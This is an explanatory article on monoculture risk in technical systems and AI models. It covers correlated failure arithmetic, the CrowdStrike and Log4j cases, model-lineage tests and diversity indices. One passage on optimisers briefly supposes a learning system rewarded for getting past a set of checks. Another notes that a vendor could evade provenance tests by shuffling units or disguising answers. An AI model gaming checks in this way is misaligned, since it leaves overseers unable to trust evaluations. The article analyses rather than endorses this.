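# Monoculture risk and how to measure hidden similarity among technical systems

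## What a monoculture is and when variety protects

In computing, a monoculture is a population of programs, machines, AI models or organisations whose members share so much that one cause can make many of them fail together. The word comes from farming. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, give the example of nineteenth-century Ireland, where a disproportionate share of the potatoes were of a single variety, the Irish Lumper, when blight arrived. The problem is more extreme in software because copies of a program are identical. A flaw in one copy is in all of them, and anyone who learns to exploit it on one machine can exploit it on the rest.

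Monoculture comes in degrees. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in widely used encryption software, affected the servers of only a fraction of merchants and left most of their customers' machines unaffected. An essay on Lawfare therefore describes the case as short of an Internet-scale monoculture, though its costs were still substantial.

A population can also look mixed but still be a monoculture. Surface variety means differences in brand, vendor, programming language, wording or code, which need not change how systems fail. Functional independence is stricter and requires that one system's failure on an input not change the probability that another fails on it. A population has hidden homogeneity when its systems have surface variety but are not functionally independent.

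In *A Rubicon* (2018), the security analyst Dan Geer gives two examples of weaknesses shared across vendors. KRACK, an attack on the Wi-Fi encryption standard WPA2, affected products from many makers because they all complied with the standard. Meltdown and Spectre were vulnerabilities that the top chipmakers had in common although nobody had imposed a common design on them. Geer compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated organisms develop the same trait under the same pressures. A list of vendors would not have revealed either weakness. Similarly, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the name of an AI model's provider or architecture is weak evidence of independence, since models from different companies pick identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

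### The 2003 report on Microsoft

The argument about software became a public dispute on September 24, 2003, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, published a report by seven security specialists. The Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers the month before. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Most of the world's desktop computers ran its operating systems, so most had the same flaws at the same time, and because the machines were connected, an attack that worked on one could spread through the others. The report also blamed the complexity of Microsoft's code, which made flaws harder to find. It concluded that "competition policy is entangled with security policy" and called on governments to act on this in their own purchasing and in regulating critical industries.

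Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a consulting firm that supplied Microsoft, over the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). His argument did not require Microsoft to be worse than its rivals. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," he told a reporter.

The industry analyst Michael Gartenberg disagreed. In *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he argued that popularity, not monoculture, explains the attacks. He held that any popular operating system draws virus writers, and that Macintosh users had suffered plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit share of the market.

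The two positions mostly concern different parts of risk. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, treat risk as the product of three quantities: the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage that follows. They accept Gartenberg's point, which concerns the first quantity, and cite a formal model in which, if all systems are equally vulnerable, rational malware writers ignore the Macintosh until it holds at least a sixth of the market. The monoculture argument mainly concerns the third quantity. If the market were evenly split, attackers might well target every part of it, but each successful attack would reach fewer machines. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware used one Windows exploit to hit about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries over a weekend, and a lone researcher stopped it largely by accident.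 Whether variety is worthwhile overall is a separate question, and one of the seven signatories, Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, later put protecting the existing infrastructure ahead of diversifying it.

### Independence and common cause in numbers

Suppose three systems each fail on 1% of inputs. If they are functionally independent, the chance that all three fail on a given input is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The first term covers the three possible pairs that can fail while the other system works, and the second covers the case in which all three fail. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the three systems are instead identical, they fail on the same inputs, and all three chances are 1%.

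In the identical set, every failure has a common cause, meaning a single fault, event or shared component that makes several systems fail. A coincident failure is any case where two or more systems fail on the same input or in the same event, whatever the reason. Independent systems also have coincident failures by chance, on that 0.03% of inputs. Seeing two systems fail together is therefore not evidence of a common cause until someone has calculated how often it would happen by chance alone.

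Real populations mostly fall between the two extremes, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each of the three systems fails on a hard input with probability 10% and never fails on an easy one. Each system still fails on 1% of inputs overall. If the systems have no connection with one another, the chance that all three fail on the same input is 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent across all inputs.

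| How the three systems relate | All three fail | At least two fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate, but with the same hard inputs | 0.01% | 0.28% | 2.71% |
| Independent | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 2.97% |
| Never fail on the same input | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 3%, because the three systems together always produce three failures per hundred inputs. Variety spreads these failures out so that they happen one at a time instead of in threes, but it does not reduce their number.

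Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two systems. Write θ_A(x) for the probability that system A fails on a particular input x, Q_A for the average of that probability over all the inputs that occur in use, and likewise for B. If nothing connects the two systems once the input is fixed, then

P(A and B both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

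The last term, the covariance, is positive when inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example with hard inputs, two systems fail together on 0.1% of inputs. The product Q_A × Q_B accounts for 0.01% and the covariance for the other 0.09%, so 90% of the joint failures come from a term that separate tests of A and B can't measure. The covariance can also be negative, when each system is strong where the other is weak. Joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the systems failed independently, and the bottom row of the table shows the best case.

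The word "independent" causes much confusion. Littlewood and Strigini found that people write about "independent" teams building "independent" versions of a program in the hope that the versions will fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition, and the first two do not guarantee it. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, independence would allow a claim that they fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini judge such claims rarely if ever correct, since programs from separate teams do fail together in experiments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports the same for programs written by different AI models.

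### One survivor, a majority, or any breach at all

The column that matters in the table depends on how the systems work together. If the service continues as long as one system survives, only the first column matters, and moving from identical to independent systems cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten thousand. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes an example from the 1970s called recovery blocks, in which a program carries spare versions of a function and runs one when an error detector finds a fault. The detector matters as much as the spares, because a working version is useful only if it can be identified.

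N-version programming doesn't use a detector of that kind. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. The second column applies to this case. Independence still helps, but much less, reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%, a factor of about 34.

In the third column, variety does harm. If a single failure is enough to bring down the whole, three independent systems are almost three times as likely to bring it down as three identical ones. Engineers call this a series system. For example, a company that stores the same secret on three different platforms has built a series system, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. This comparison assumes that each of the varied systems is as likely to fail as the common one would have been. In practice the disadvantage may be larger, if the company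 has one good team and must spread it over three platforms.

The same group of systems can be in several columns at once, depending on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the root servers of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns Internet names into numerical addresses. There are thirteen, and the service is designed to continue as long as one remains. Because they are at separate sites, the chance of losing all thirteen to fire, flood or broken hardware is extremely small. Physically attacking all the premises would take close to thirteen times the effort of attacking one. Flooding the servers with traffic from hijacked computers around the Internet would not multiply the attacker's effort in this way, and the servers' failures would become strongly correlated. An intruder might also corrupt just one server in a way that subtly subverts the entire set, and against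 that threat the thirteen form a series system. If each server independently had a 1% chance of letting such an intruder in, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%.

Intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack, show the trade-off within one installation. If an operator runs several and treats an alarm from any of them as real, an attack goes undetected only when every detector misses it. Adding a different detector can therefore catch attacks the others miss, but it also adds its own false alarms.

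### Chance faults and opponents who search

So far the inputs have arisen by chance, but the case is very different when somebody or something chooses them. Geer says that redundancy, in the sense of extra copies, protects against random faults but adds to the risk from "sentient opponents", because each copy carries the same vulnerability. His examples of random faults in The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer* are a driver who knocks over a telephone pole and a backhoe that digs up a fibre cable. A second line along another road protects against both, but not against an attacker who knows a flaw in the equipment at the end of every line.

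The opponent can be any optimiser, meaning anything that tries many inputs and keeps what works. It could be a burglar, a program that generates attacks automatically, or a learning system whose reward depends on getting past a set of checks.

A rare shared failure matters much more when an optimiser is searching for it than when inputs arrive by chance. Suppose three systems all fail on the same input, which makes up one in a million ordinary requests. A service that handles a thousand requests a day will meet that input about once in a thousand days, which many operators could accept. An optimiser that finds the input can send it every time. Assessing the risk from chance faults therefore means estimating how often shared failures occur, while assessing the risk from an optimiser means estimating whether any exist and how much work it takes to find one. A low all-fail rate, which is the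 share of inputs on which every system fails, is good evidence that shared failures will rarely occur by chance but poor evidence that an optimiser won't find one.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Geer, Jardine and Leverett calculate that an organisation which stops 99% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of the first 459, if the attacks are independent. If it stops 90%, its chance falls below 1% after only 44 attacks. Placing barriers one behind another helps the defender, because the attacker must get past all of them. Two independent barriers that each stop 99% of attempts let through one in ten thousand. Like the table, that figure assumes independence, and the second barrier adds no protection against a method that defeats both.

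Probability still has a place in security. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate" describes the mechanism of a failure, and that to a system's owner the next new kind of intrusion is as uncertain as the next hardware fault. The difference comes after a discovery, when intruders may exploit a hole intensively until somebody closes it. They add that the effort needed to exploit a shared weakness varies. Attacking thirteen servers with identical software takes thirteen times the guessing if each has its own well-chosen password, but almost no extra effort if they all have the same back door. One shared failure may therefore be enough for an opponent, depending on transfer, the success of an attack developed against one system when the attacker tries it on another.

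### Choices to make before measuring

A measure of monoculture reduces a population of systems to a number. That number can change a great deal with decisions unrelated to how the systems behave, so it is better to make those decisions openly and before seeing results.

Measuring diversity requires deciding which systems belong to the population and what counts as a separate kind. A population's effective number is the number of equally common, wholly distinct kinds that would give the same diversity score. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman computed an effective number of 1.386 for the desktop computer market of June 2013, in which Windows had 91.51%, the Mac 7.20% and Linux 1.28%. When they counted each version of each operating system as a separate kind, the same market scored 3.971. They suspect that the true figure lies between the two and nearer the lower one, because the versions share millions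 of lines of code.

The choice of members also affects statistical tests. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When the researchers analysed them alone, the forests seemed barely correlated beyond what the difficulty of the cases would explain. As the researchers added models of other types, correlation among the same forests appeared. An evaluator who tests only similar models may therefore miss their correlation, because a case that they all get wrong looks the same as a case that is hard for any model. The evaluator needs a different type of model that gets the case right to tell the two apart.

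The number of kinds also depends on how products are weighted. Five products from five vendors count as five kinds if each has equal weight, but as barely more than one if they are weighted by users and 95% of users have chosen the same product. Geer, Jardine and Leverett list records, dollars, users and incoming links among the possible measures of concentration. The number of machines is the natural weight for a worm that spreads from machine to machine, but probably not for a regulator worried about hospitals or power stations, where a few computers may matter more than a million in homes.

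"Failure" also needs a definition. If two of three programs give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct one. If their wrong answers differ, neither can outvote it, and somebody may notice the disagreement. An evaluator who records only whether each answer is right or wrong will score both cases the same. Similarly, a server can fail by not responding or by returning corrupted data without reporting an error. A backup helps only with the first kind of failure, unless something can detect the second.

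The result also depends on which inputs are tested. In the example with hard inputs above, the three systems fail together a hundred times more often than independent systems would. On the hard inputs alone, each system fails on 10% and all three fail on 0.1%, exactly what independence predicts. Both results are correct. They differ because observed agreement must be compared with a null model, a statistical description of what independent systems would do, and the evaluator must decide whether shared difficulty is part of that baseline or part of the problem. Jo and colleagues want theory to settle this, and they recommend repeating the analysis under every baseline that seems reasonable. The choice matters because an operator who must handle whatever inputs arrive faces the same joint failure whether it came from a shared bug or from a case that was hard for every system.

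When opponents choose the inputs, average performance on past inputs can be badly misleading, because opponents control the mix. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask for the performance of intrusion detectors by category of attack, with finer categories than testers had used. Two detectors with the same average may miss the same attacks, or each may catch what the other misses.

Finally, the number of systems that must fail before harm follows depends on the harm, even when the systems are the same. If three hospitals hold copies of a patient's record, the record stays available as long as one copy survives, but it stays secret only if none leaks. Designers can sometimes set both thresholds. Secret sharing, for example, can split a piece of data among five servers so that any three can reconstruct it. A thief must then break into three servers to read the data, and the owner loses it only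 when three are gone.

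## Finding the components that different products share

The most direct way to look for a common cause is to list the parts of each system and see which ones recur. Suppose a banking regulator wants to know whether ten customer-service assistants could fail together. Ten vendors sell them to different banks under different names. Eight of the assistants use the same base model, model M, and the other two each use a different one. A base model is a large general-purpose AI model that a vendor adapts for its own product. At the start, the regulator doesn't know which base models the assistants use.

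For each product, the regulator records the supplier, the company that hosts it, the software libraries inside it, the security agents on its servers (programs that watch a machine for attacks), the channel that delivers its updates, the base model and the source of its data. Each entry needs a version, a date and a note of where the information came from. If a vendor will not say, the entry should read "unknown", because readers can easily mistake a blank for a difference between products.

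The regulator next draws a dependency graph, in which every product and component is a node and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it depends on. Components have components of their own, so the regulator asks the same questions about those. If a product can switch between two suppliers, the graph has to mark them as alternatives, since the product fails only if both do. The regulator then removes one node at a time, follows the arrows back, and counts the products that fail.

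In the example, products 1 to 5 run their own copies of M. Products 6 to 8 send each customer's question to a copy that M's developer hosts on cloud A.

| Component that fails | Products that use it directly | Number of products that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model M itself | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| Cloud A | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 7 |
| Cloud B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 6 |
| The developer's hosted copy of M | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |

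Only four vendors have contracts with cloud A, but an outage there stops seven products because the hosted copy of M goes down too. Cloud B has more direct customers, but an outage there stops fewer products. No single failure stops all ten, though a flaw in M during an outage of cloud A would leave only product 10 working.

The number of products affected depends as much on what goes wrong as on which component fails. A flaw in M, such as a type of question it mishandles, is in all eight products. If M's developer goes offline, only the three products that rely on its servers stop working.

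### Bills of materials and the Log4j flaw

Much of this work can be automated for the libraries inside a product. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, how the components depend on one another, who compiled the list, and when. An operator who has these lists and hears of a flaw in a library can search them for that library instead of writing to every vendor.

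A flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs, showed why it is useful to know which components different products share. An attacker could take over a server by sending it text that contained a certain kind of instruction. If the program logged the text, Log4j would fetch code from a machine of the attacker's choosing and run it. The text could go in a user name, a search box or anything else that the server was likely to record.

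Many operators didn't know they had Log4j, because their vendor had used a package that used another package that used Log4j. Google's open-source researchers examined the main public repository of Java packages and found that the library was more than one level down in more than 80% of the affected packages, and at least five levels down in most. This also slowed repairs, because the maintainers at each level often had to wait for the level below. The US minimum allowed an SBOM to stop at the first level if it gave enough detail to trace the rest, and such a list would have left out most of these copies.

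An SBOM also covers only the package the vendor ships, so it normally won't list the cloud provider, a security agent the customer installed, or data files that arrive after installation. Newer SBOM formats have fields for AI models and training data, but vendors choose what to enter in them. And if a listed library has a flaw, attackers may not be able to reach it in that product. Vendors publish separate statements about whether they can.

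### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest recent example of a common cause would not have appeared in an SBOM. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to Windows machines running its security agent, the Falcon sensor, and the machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company withdrew the file at 05:27. The file affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

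CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch. The definition for this type of rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had been there since February, but it did no harm while the rules accepted anything in the 21st field, as those in the four earlier sets did. One of the rules sent out on July 19 required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

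Unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks failed together because one company, CrowdStrike, could change the software on all their machines within the same hour. CrowdStrike released the file of rules without sending it to a small group first. Customers could choose to run the sensor one or two versions behind the latest, but they could not delay the file because that setting did not apply to files of rules. An inventory therefore needs a separate entry for the update channel, since two companies running different versions of the sensor might look diverse and still receive the same file at the same moment.

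The faulty file did not affect CrowdStrike customers' Mac or Linux machines, Windows machines with sensors older than version 7.11, or machines that were offline during the 78 minutes. A node labelled "CrowdStrike" would therefore have overstated the number of machines at risk. Fewer than 1% of all Windows machines crashed, but that share understates the damage. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises, many of which run critical services.

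CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. Staging leaves the shared component in place but limits how many machines fail at once. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and engineers had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

### What supplier surveys measure

Nobody has a dependency graph for a whole industry, so regulators ask firms to name their suppliers. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which 118 firms answered. It asked each firm for its top three outside providers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most frequently named providers made up these shares of all the providers named:

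| Type of supplier | Share of the top three, 2024 | Change since the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 73% | Somewhat lower |
| Models | 44% | Up from 18% |
| Data | 33% | Up from 25% |

Concentration among model suppliers more than doubled in two years. Firms also relied more on outside suppliers, which provided a third of all AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022.

The survey's percentages are shares of mentions, not shares of the firms that a failure would reach. Suppose ten firms each name two cloud providers, and one provider is on every list. That provider has 50% of the mentions, and its failure would reach all ten firms. If each firm named only one provider and five named that one, it would still have 50% of the mentions, but its failure would reach only five firms. The percentages also give a minor supplier the same weight as one that a bank cannot operate without.

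Firms can report only what they know about, and 46% of those using or planning to use AI said they had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use. The Bank of England attributes this largely to third-party models. Respondents expected "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks. In the ten-product example, a bank would probably name the vendor of its assistant as the model supplier. If ten banks did this, the survey would list ten suppliers but not M.

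### American products built on Chinese models

A seven-month US congressional investigation tried to identify the AI models underlying three companies' services. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the resulting report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers set during training), modify it and run it privately. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models.

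The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It based its model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Users could not have learned this from the name, and Anysphere disclosed the connection only after the release (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Entries like this also go out of date. By November, Anysphere had told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

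It is hard to say how common such products are. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of those models were Chinese. The House report says that spending data like this could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no billing record. The figure could also be too high, since developers who use OpenRouter are probably keener than most to shop around for cheap models.

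"Chinese" is too broad a category for measuring monoculture. Airbnb's models come from Alibaba and Cursor's from Moonshot, so a flaw in one developer's weights may not be in the other's. But a change in the law could affect both. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, which would affect all contractors that use these models at once, regardless of the developer.

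### Testing lineage when the vendor does not disclose it

If a vendor won't name its base model, an evaluator can sometimes identify it by testing. The simplest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files and match when the files are identical. DoorDash told the committees that it validates model files this way. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. Vendors usually change the weights. They may fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, prune it by removing parts, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely. A lineage test has to recognise a model after such changes.

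The strongest tests need the weights of both models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. It relies on the fact that the units in a neural network layer have no natural order. Training begins from random numbers, so if two models started separately, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. The test matches each unit of one model to the most similar unit of the other and measures how well the matching preserves the original order. It produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least that much agreement if the models had started independently.

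Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 public models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 of the 210 pairs that had a common origin, with p-values too small for the computer to represent, even though one of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A vendor could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its behaviour. A second test resists shuffling by matching the units in two ways and checking whether the matchings agree. It also separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, but its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee.

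Thakur and Khoury's method classifies two models as related if they are more similar than any pair in a comparison set of models known to be unrelated. It made no errors on two benchmarks of small models, and it correctly sorted ten public models into three that descended from Llama 2 and seven that did not. With n models in the comparison set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), so a set of seven guarantees only a chance of at most one in eight. Some other methods work poorly on pruned models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested pruned versions of Llama 2 and found that one fingerprint based on weights showed almost no connection to the original.

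More often the evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same T prompts and calculate the share on which both produce the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The evaluator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors, and claims descent only if μ is significantly higher than every control's rate. Suppose the suspect agrees with M on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 54%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is 3.6 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the same gap would be only 1.1 standard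 errors and could easily be due to chance.

On two benchmarks with more than 600 models between them, 90% to 95% of the cases of descent that the test identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real cases. With more prompts, the test found more real cases, but a larger share of the cases it identified were false because it began to detect slight similarities between models that merely had similar training. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, fewer than 10% of the cases it identified on the more varied benchmark were real.

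A more selective approach is to look for inherited mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, search for multiple-choice questions on which the base model reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives, then count how often the suspected derivative gives the same wrong answer. In one illustration, a derived model matched its source on 39 of 40 such questions and an unrelated model on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, found between 7% and 19%. Much of the difference came from how the evaluators phrased the prompts. When every model received prompts in the same plain format, the best older method found 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

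Suppose the vendors of products 6, 7 and 8 describe their models only as "proprietary". After the first round of questions, the regulator knows of five products that use M and six that use cloud B, so cloud B looks like the larger risk. But the true count for M could be anywhere from five to eight. The regulator could then test the three products for M. If all three use it and each test has an 87.8% chance of detecting it, the chance of detecting it in all three is 0.878³, or about 68%, assuming that the misses are independent.

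False alarms become a problem when the regulator has no particular base model in mind. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per comparison, a product that the regulator checks against 100 unrelated models has a 63% chance of matching at least one, again assuming independence. Nikolić and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons, and anyone searching a long list of candidates needs to do the same. Neither their test nor Stemma is designed to handle a vendor who disguises a model's answers.

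If the base model's developer cooperates, an evaluator can get exact p-values without the suspect's weights. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures how well the suspect predicts passages from the base model's training data, then checks whether its success follows the order in which the base model was trained on them. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can match that order only by chance. The test gave p-values of about one in a hundred million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It requires the training data in order, which many developers are reluctant to release. It also indicated that the documentation of one widely used research model names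 the wrong training set, so even an open model's entry in an inventory may need checking.

### Shared parts and shared failures

An inventory can uncover a common cause before it does any damage. No record of past crashes would have revealed CrowdStrike's missing 21st value, but anyone could have known that millions of machines took files from the same channel. An inventory cannot establish how the products will behave.

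Products that share a component don't always fail together. CrowdStrike's Mac and Linux customers kept working even though they had the same supplier as its Windows customers. A program that contained Log4j was safe from the 2021 attack if it never logged text from outsiders. Fine-tuning can also make a model behave very differently from its base model. When Zhu and colleagues compared the outputs of several models, they found that CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. So some of the eight products that use M may have lost a flaw that the others still have, or may have a filter that catches it.

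Products that share no components are not necessarily functionally independent either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and their tests correctly classed the pair as independent. This means that the starting weights were independent, but the models may still make the same mistakes. The tests also class a distilled model, which is trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers, as independent of the model it imitates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

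Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen call the danger from shared suppliers "concentration risk" and the danger from similar behaviour "correlation risk". Their study, summarised in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), draws on 50 expert interviews and does not measure how often either occurs. The distinction is still useful because an inventory is a good way to find concentration risk but a poor way to find correlation risk. If a bank has several AI agents check one another's work, for example, a mistake they all make will look like confirmation, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns. This can happen even when the agents run on different models.

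In the ten-product example, a complete inventory would show that there are three base models and that products 9 and 10 do not use M, but not whether either product answers correctly when M is wrong. The regulator has to put the same questions to all ten products to find that out.

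## Counting how many different kinds there are

The ten assistants in the inventory come from ten vendors and use three base models. Neither count shows that eight of the ten use model M. Ecologists have the same problem with species when they compare forests or reefs, and most measures of software diversity come from their work.

### From shares to effective numbers

Two long-established indices use the share of each kind as well as the number of kinds. Write p_i for the share of the population that belongs to kind i. Shannon entropy is

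H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

and it measures how uncertain someone would be about the kind of a product picked at random. Simpson's index is

Σ p_i²,

the chance that two random picks are of the same kind, if the first product goes back before the second pick. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration and call it the Herfindahl index. For the ten assistants it is 0.1 by vendor and 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 by base model. Competition authorities usually work in percentages, which turns these figures into 1,000 and 6,600.

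The raw values are easy to misread. Ecologists often subtract Simpson's index from 1 so that a higher value means more diversity. If five of ten equally common vendors left a market, that version would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, imagines two bird communities that each have 50 equally common species but share none. A popular formula for comparing communities, applied to the same index, gives them a similarity of 0.99 out of 1.

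Jost's remedy is to convert the index into an effective number, which is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same index value. With D equally common kinds, Simpson's index (Σp_i²) is 1/D and Shannon entropy (H) is ln D, so the effective numbers are 1/Σp_i² and e^H respectively. Both are 10 when counting by vendor, but they are 1.52 and 1.89 when counting by base model.

The two results differ because they weight rare kinds differently. Hill numbers make that weighting explicit with a parameter q, called the order:

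D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 0, every kind adds 1 to the sum whatever its share, so the result is the number of kinds, 3. At q = 2, the result is 1.52, and M accounts for 0.64 of the 0.66 in the sum, so the two rare models have little effect on it. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it approaches e^H there, which weights each kind in proportion to its share. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, or 1.25.

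For monoculture, choosing an order means assuming something about where a flaw will appear. Suppose a flaw in one of the three base models stops every product built on it. If each model is equally likely to have the flaw, the average loss is a third of the products, or 1/D_0. If a model's chance of having the flaw is proportional to the number of products that use it, perhaps because attackers prefer popular targets, the average loss is 66%, or 1/D_2. If an attacker always targets the most popular model, the loss is 80%, or 1/D_∞.

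### Kinds that are partly alike

Hill numbers treat any two products as either the same kind or wholly distinct. Products 1 and 2 both use M, but their vendors may have fine-tuned it differently, so neither description fits. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, deal with such cases by adding a similarity matrix Z. Its entry Z_ij is a number from 0, if kinds i and j have nothing in common, to 1, if they are identical. The average similarity between kind i and a random member of the population is then

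(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j.

Leinster and Cobbold describe this as the kind's ordinariness, and their effective number is

D_q = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

If every kind is wholly distinct, its ordinariness equals its share and the formula gives the Hill numbers again. At order 2 it becomes

D_2 = 1 / Σ_i Σ_j p_i Z_ij p_j,

which is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random picks.

For the ten assistants, each product counts as its own kind with a share of 0.1. Two picks have 100 possible outcomes. In 10 of them, both picks are the same product, with similarity 1. In 56, they are two different products that use M. If those pairs have similarity 0.9 and all other pairs of different products have similarity 0, the average is (10 + 56 × 0.9)/100 = 0.604. The effective number is then 1/0.604, or about 1.7, compared with 10 when counting by vendor alone. If the similarity between products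 that use M is 0.5, the average falls to 0.38 and the effective number rises to 2.6.

A similarity matrix also makes the result less sensitive to how people draw the boundaries between kinds. Leinster and Cobbold give an example of three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. Biologists then reclassify the most common one as two species of 30% each. If the two new species count as completely distinct, the effective number at infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, it rises only to 1.75.

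### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, obtain an effective number from the same kind of matrix by a different route. They divide the similarity matrix of n items by n and compute its eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that describe how the items group together. These eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the entropy formula:

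VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to every order by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula. They also proved that when any two items are either identical or completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues equal each kind's share of the items.

If the eight products on M were identical, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares of the three base models. With a similarity of 0.9 they are 0.73, 0.1, 0.1 and seven of 0.01. The largest represents what the eight products have in common, and the seven small ones represent the differences among them. At order 1, which is the original version of the score, those small eigenvalues add up to a considerable effect:

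| Similarity among the products on M | Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 6.48 | 4.17 |
| 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.66 | 2.75 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.52 |

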